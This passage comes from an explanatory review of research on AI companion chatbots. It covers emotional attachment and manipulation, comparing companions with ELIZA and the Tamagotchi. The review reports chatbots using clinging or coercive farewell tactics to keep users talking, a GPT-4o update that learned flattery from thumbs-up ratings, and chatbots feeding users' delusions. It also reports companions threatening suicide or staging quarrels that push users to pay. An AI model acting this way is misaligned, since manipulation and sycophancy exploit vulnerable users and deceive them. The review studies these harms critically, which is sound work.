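In a later experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and imagined that they used the app. The clinging and coercive replies made them more inclined to give it up, but the hint did not, so by this measure the tactic that held people longest was also the least risky for the company. The participants in the chat experiment were paid strangers who had been instructed to say goodbye, so the results may not apply to a lonely person who talks to the same companion every night.

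### Could a fixed script send the same messages?

A fixed script sent the messages, so every participant in the same group received the same sentence, whatever they had talked about. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked just as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15.

Recognising a goodbye is also easy. To find out how often users say goodbye, De Freitas and colleagues searched old conversations for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl", and manual checks confirmed that this worked well. Users had said goodbye in 23 per cent of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12 per cent of those with two newer companions. Weizenbaum could easily have added "goodbye" to ELIZA's keywords, with "Before you go" as the reply.

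The companion's next line would be harder to script. In the sample of 250, everyone who replied to the hint showed curiosity, often by asking what the companion wanted to say. A programmer could prepare a dozen answers, but a language model can respond to whatever the user has said. In the experiment, GPT-4 took over after the fixed sentence, so the results show that a script can start the extra conversation, but not that it could keep it going.

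The audit also doesn't show who devised the tactics in the commercial apps. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that developers may have written them into the instructions, or that they may have emerged from training. On apps where users create the characters, a user may have described a jealous girlfriend. Flourish, which didn't use these tactics, also runs on a language model, so the technology doesn't make them inevitable. The researchers attribute the difference to the app's purpose, which is plausible, but one app is a weak basis for comparison.

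### A flattering update to GPT-4o

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o released on 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering people, the chatbot validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI says it did not intend this, and it began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

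*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that training had given too much weight to users' immediate thumbs-up ratings. The programmer Simon Willison had found the first explanation thin, but in *2nd May 2025* (2025) he welcomed the fuller one. He compared it to the report a company publishes after an outage, but for a fault in a model's personality.

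This closely resembles what Williams and colleagues had produced with simulated users a few months earlier. People chose to use thumbs-up ratings as a training signal, and the model learned to flatter users because flattery earned those ratings. This is probably the best evidence that a widely used chatbot has learned such a tactic without anyone programming it. But the evidence depends on OpenAI's account, because outsiders cannot repeat the training without the thumbs-up signal to see whether the flattery disappears. The problem came to light quickly because anyone could notice it, and a model that flattered only two users in a hundred might have stayed in service much longer.

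### Chat logs from people with delusions

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the chatbot logs of 19 people whose conversations had fed delusional beliefs. The logs contain about 391,000 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was about 82, so a few must have been very long. Nine people had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and nine had discussed whether the AI was sentient. Four felt they had supernatural powers, and three felt someone was watching them.

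The researchers found sycophancy and delusional content in conversations with both GPT-4o and GPT-5, but did not have enough data to say whether the newer model was better. They could not tell which model nine of the participants had used.

The logs show in detail what the chatbots wrote to people in this state, which a survey could not. But everyone in the sample had gone through a spiral, and without logs from similar people who had not, nobody can say whether these chatbots were unusually agreeable. Illness may also be a cause of heavy use and agreement rather than a result, since a person who is becoming ill may spend more hours with a chatbot and press it harder to agree. It could be both in the same conversation, as in the model by Chandra and colleagues, where the user's remark and the chatbot's support strengthen each other.

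*DelusionEval* (2026) isolates the chatbot's part with a method similar to the counterfactual bots on YouTube. The researchers took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people who reported such spirals and had current models continue them. They then checked the new replies for 16 behaviours associated with delusional spirals and compared them with the original chatbot's replies. Both replies follow the same history, so any difference between them must come from the models or from chance. The current models still showed these behaviours.

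This test is demanding because each model must continue a conversation that has already gone wrong with another chatbot's help. A model that fails might have steered the same person elsewhere if it had been used from the start, and passing doesn't rule out that a model would have gone wrong over several weeks of its own conversations. The person's messages are also fixed, so the test can't show how they would have responded to a new model. If one had told the man with the faster-than-light theory that his equations were wrong, he might have reconsidered, argued, or opened a different chatbot.

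## Case reports, interviews and surveys of users

Chat logs record what people typed but seldom show what they thought they were talking to. To learn that, researchers have to ask them or rely on a witness. The best-known report of this kind is about one user of ELIZA, who left no account of her own.

### Weizenbaum's secretary

A secretary who had watched Weizenbaum build ELIZA, and knew it was a machine, asked him to leave the room while she used it. He told the story in a 1967 article, "Contextual Understanding by Computers", and again in his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, but not in his 1966 paper. In the book, he also recalls that when he suggested recording everyone's conversations with ELIZA so that he could examine them, people accused him of wanting to spy on their most intimate thoughts.

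In the 1976 passage, which Bonard partly reprints, Weizenbaum writes that even educated people attribute far too much to a technology they do not understand. That explanation doesn't fit his secretary very well, because she had watched him write the program for months, though she may still not have understood it.

Later versions of the story are more dramatic, with a simpler program and a more attached user. According to IEEE Spectrum, she "insisted" that Weizenbaum leave so that she could talk to ELIZA in private. In the passage that Bonard reprints, she asks him to leave, and he gives no reason for her request. The magazine also describes ELIZA as only 200 lines of code. Bonard gives that length for a version in BASIC, but the restored original has about 2,600 lines, including its supporting code.

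The anecdote is weak evidence that a person can want to confide in a program without mistaking it for a human, because the man the secretary sent away was her employer, and few people like their boss to read over their shoulder. The protest about recordings is weak evidence for the same reason. One secretary's reaction also doesn't show how common such reactions were. According to IEEE Spectrum, Weizenbaum theorised from such cases that modern life had left people so desperate for connection that they put their judgement aside, but her reaction is even weaker support for a claim that broad.

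### A toy that needed feeding

The Tamagotchi, an egg-shaped toy from 1996, had a small screen showing a creature that needed food, play, cleaning and medicine. A few counters ran down over time, the toy beeped when one got low, and the creature died if its owner ignored it for too long. The toy could not hold a conversation, and its rules were the same for every owner.

Children and adults became very attached to it. The podcast *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) includes old recordings of the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who argues that such objects press our "evolutionary buttons" because people are built to respond to anything that seems to need care. She says that if people can interact with a machine, even a tiny amount of intelligence leads them to credit it with life and mind. She thought the long debate about whether machines really understand had distracted people from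 asking what they themselves would do for a machine.

Karpas adds that owners obviously knew the toy was not sentient and looked after it anyway. The beliefs of the children Turkle spoke to were less clear. In her book *Alone Together* (2011), she describes an eight-year-old who three times refused to press the reset button on a dead Tamagotchi and persuaded her mother to buy a new one. Children sometimes called digital pets and robot toys "alive enough", which leaves open whether they believed the toys were alive. Attachment therefore doesn't require language or a firm belief that the toy is alive, although some owners may have believed this slightly more than they would have told a scientist.

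### Sixteen people in love with a chatbot

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had begun a romantic relationship with a chatbot between the ages of 18 and 25. Ten of the relationships were ongoing. After an interview of about an hour, 13 participants also shared parts of their chat histories, most by pasting screenshots under prompts that asked for examples such as a bedtime conversation. This let the researchers read some of what the chatbots had written, but the participants chose the excerpts, and the other three participants' accounts relied on memory alone.

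The chatbots' behaviour fell into three broad groups. Some of it created intimacy quickly. One companion more or less proposed marriage, and another, when sent a photo of a place the user was visiting, claimed to have eaten at a restaurant nearby. Some behaviour made users feel responsible for the relationship. The rest overstepped limits users had tried to set, with jealousy, unwanted sexual talk or quarrels. When one woman told her companion she wanted to break up, it replied that it would kill itself if she left. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat frightened her enough that she is wary of trying another companion.

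Chen and Hiniker call the tactics behind such experiences *relationship-based deceptive patterns*, which they define as interface features that exploit people's impulse to build and tend relationships, so that users act in the product's interests instead of their own. These patterns predate language models. One of the paper's older examples is "confirmshaming", in which a dialogue box uses emotional wording to make users feel that declining an offer is a disappointment. A person writes the message once, and everyone who clicks "no" sees the same one.

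The paper repeatedly describes companions as "designed" to hold on to users, but interviews and screenshots can't establish that. Six of the 16 people used general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, which their makers do not market mainly as romantic partners. The companion that threatened suicide was a character that a user of the app had based on a mentally ill man in a novel, so part of its behaviour probably came from the novel. Other tactics may have come from the company's instructions or from training.

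One woman's case shows how a written rule and generated replies can together lead a user to spend money. Her app gave her a fixed number of free messages a day. When she and her AI companion argued, it would angrily block her, and she used up her free messages trying to win it back, then had to pay for more. The company set the limit, but it could profit from the quarrels even if nobody had planned them.

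### The same request from a toy and an app

Both the Tamagotchi and the companion app prompt their owners to care for them. The Tamagotchi's hunger was pretend, but its beep accurately signalled that a counter in the program had run low. The owner could see on the screen what was missing and press a button to supply it, which was enough for a while. Anyone could learn how the signal worked.

A student in Chen and Hiniker's study told his AI companion that he was tired of studying and asked how it was doing. It replied that his remark had made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once he was busy or his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it. The companion's reply drew on what he had just said, which a simple device's beep could not do, and turned his tiredness into a reason for him to comfort the companion. No screen showed him whether anything in the program corresponded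 to the worry.

Another participant told her companion every morning that she loved it. It kept asking whether she really did, or only wanted it to meet some need of hers. "I kept swearing," she said, but its replies still expressed disbelief. A Tamagotchi's owner can fill its meter, but this companion could answer each reassurance with a new doubt, so her reassurances were never enough.

Julian De Freitas's team tested farewell tactics in companion apps. According to a Harvard summary of his work, he calls companions "hyper attachment objects" because he thinks conversation adds reciprocity and personal feedback that an inanimate object can't offer. He also distinguishes secure attachment from a dysfunctional kind, which may develop when a companion responds inconsistently.

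This evidence does not establish that an app creates stronger attachment than a toy. A child who carries a Tamagotchi to school may be as devoted as an adult with a chatbot, and both may grieve. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes analyses of Reddit posts, which became sadder and more negative after two chatbot updates, especially among users who felt they had lost an attachment figure. There is a stronger case that an app can steer its user's decisions in ways a toy cannot. One participant's companion told her that her dress looked bad and she should change before the party, whereas a Tamagotchi could get its owner to feed it but could not give such advice.

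### What users believe about the machine's feelings

Chen and Hiniker's participants held a range of beliefs about their companions. One man said that he and his companion both knew it was virtual, but that he still felt it existed and was deeply moved when it said it wished it could cook for him. A woman asked her companion whether it would find her if it came into the real world. When it promised to, she concluded that it "probably really did love me". Another participant's companion told her that its existence was simply the truth. These replies asserted that somebody was there, which ELIZA's sympathy had only implied.

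Other studies found attachment among people who had no such belief. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), which analysed online posts, reports that users gave emotional significance to conversations they knew were artificial. *Human 2.0?*, a review, describes research on the companion app Replika that combined Reddit posts with interviews of 21 users. Users said that AI friends eased loneliness, lacked sentience, tended to agree with them, and could become addictive, opinions that people can apparently hold at the same time.

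Surveys give very different figures depending on the question. In a study published in 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans how far ChatGPT was capable of having experiences, and 67 per cent chose a point above the lowest on the scale. That figure includes people who were almost sure it had none. When the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, asked American adults in 2023 whether any existing AI system was sentient, about one in five said yes. In the ChatGPT study, people who used it more tended to give higher ratings, but the survey can't show whether use leads to the belief or the reverse.

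The same problem arises when researchers count how many users have a relationship with a chatbot. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), only 11.8 per cent of chatbot users named companionship as their main reason for using one. But 51 per cent used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when they described their relationship with the chatbot in their own words. Among those who shared their chat histories, 92.9 per cent had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship. A newspaper could report any of these figures as the share of users who treat a chatbot as a companion.

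### Attachment, addiction and plain usefulness

Strong feelings and heavy use are not enough to show that someone is addicted. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found that researchers measure "AI dependence" with scales adapted from research on social media, smartphones or the internet, or with scales they created themselves. Some include questions about craving and withdrawal that may conflate emotional dependence with practical dependence. Others measure closeness to the chatbot rather than dependence.

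A questionnaire that asks only whether people feel uneasy when ChatGPT is down can't distinguish emotional attachment from practical reliance. A translator with a deadline and a widower who talks to it every night about his wife could get the same score. A keen Tamagotchi owner in 1997 might have scored highly on a similar question too. The review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* cites work that treats a feeling of "incompleteness" without AI as a sign of emotional attachment, but people can also feel incomplete without a practical aid such as their glasses.

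Researchers are developing better measures. An editorial, *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, describes a 15-item scale that Kasturiratna and Hartanto tested in five studies with 1,259 people. The scale separately measures emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and moral regard for the AI. The editorial also proposes a condition called "AI attachment dysregulation", in which a person can't adapt when a particular AI relationship changes or ends, but notes that this is "not an established syndrome". It leaves open whether such distress is more than an understandable response to loss.

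Some people are deeply attached to chatbots, and some of them struggle to stop using them. Calling this a new addiction, or equating it with attachment to a person, goes beyond the current evidence.

### Asking people about their own filter bubble

Researchers have also asked people whether they live in a filter bubble, although someone in an effective one might not notice it. Opariuc-Dan, Tasențe and Popescu (2026), in *Scroll. Like. Divide. The filter bubble effect on electoral perceptions*, developed a questionnaire for this purpose and gave it to 451 Romanian Facebook users before an election in 2025. Its four parts, of eight statements each, cover awareness that an algorithm selects posts, the variety of sources people think they see, how closely their feed matches their views, and repetitive engagement. The researchers dropped a fifth part, on echo chambers, because the answers to it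 were too inconsistent in early testing.

People who were more aware of the algorithm also tended to report a more like-minded feed (a correlation of 0.38). Opariuc-Dan and colleagues conclude that awareness does not protect users. But people may also infer that an algorithm is at work because they notice that their feed agrees with them. A survey taken at a single moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

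The abstract also states that the largest of three groups consisted of younger people with high awareness, strong confirmation bias and a lot of repeated engagement, but the paper's tables contradict this. Standardised scores must average about zero across the whole sample, and they do so only if this group is the smallest, with 7.3 per cent of participants, or about 33 people. The largest group was older and scored slightly below average on agreement and engagement. The younger group also scored high on all four parts, including variety of sources, so some of them may just tend to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of content.

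The researchers did not examine anyone's feed. A person whose friends all vote the same way could truthfully agree that their feed reinforces their beliefs even if Facebook showed every post in chronological order. The survey therefore measures a perception that could come from a ranking algorithm, a simple list or a person's choice of friends.

### Who comes forward

Fewer than 7 per cent of the 6,625 people who opened the Romanian survey finished it. Self-selection is a more serious problem in studies of companion apps. Chen and Hiniker advertised for participants on Reddit, Discord and the Chinese platform RedNote, and wrote directly to people who had posted about their relationships. They acknowledge that these people may differ from casual users, and that stigma may have kept others away. A second paper, *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), appears to rest on the same 16 interviews,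 so it is not independent support. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) recruited only from Reddit forums about AI companions and gives a similar warning.

Even in those forums, romance is not the main subject. *Technically Love* (2026) sorted 3,292 Reddit posts and found that 200 (6 per cent) described a romantic or affectionate relationship with a companion. About five times as many were about technical matters, such as faults, image generation and accounts. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) used language models to classify 5,504 posts from eight companion communities. Although the search terms favoured the language of relationships, only 45 per cent of the posts were about the writer's own relationship with a bot, and a third of those contained no emotional language from the writer.

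Selection can also make companions look better than they are. In *Chatbots as social companions* (2023), 82 per cent of companion users described only positive effects on themselves, while only 25 per cent of non-users spoke of such relationships in wholly positive terms. People who dislike a companion probably stop using it, so surveys of current users miss them. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) reports that a Carnegie Mellon team is studying court documents from cases of alleged harm because private conversations are so hard to obtain. Those documents can show how a disaster unfolded, but they overrepresent bad outcomes because pleasant conversations don't lead to lawsuits.

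*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) matched Reddit users who had started using companion chatbots with similar users who had not, and compared how their language changed. The companion users expressed more emotion and focused more on other people, but they also wrote more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. Matching makes the comparison fairer but can't remove every difference between the groups. For example, a man whose marriage has just ended might download a companion and write about loneliness because of the breakup, which his earlier posts may not have hinted at.

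Comparison with simple programs is harder, because no similar set of interviews exists with adults who used ELIZA or another scripted program every day for months. Few people had access to ELIZA in the 1960s, and they used it from a shared terminal, whereas a companion app is available on the user's phone all night. Suppose either kind of program leads one user in 10,000 into a troubling attachment. A script with 300 users would then have about a 3 per cent chance of producing at least one case, while an app with 10 million users would produce about 1,000 cases, and some of those users would post about their experience.
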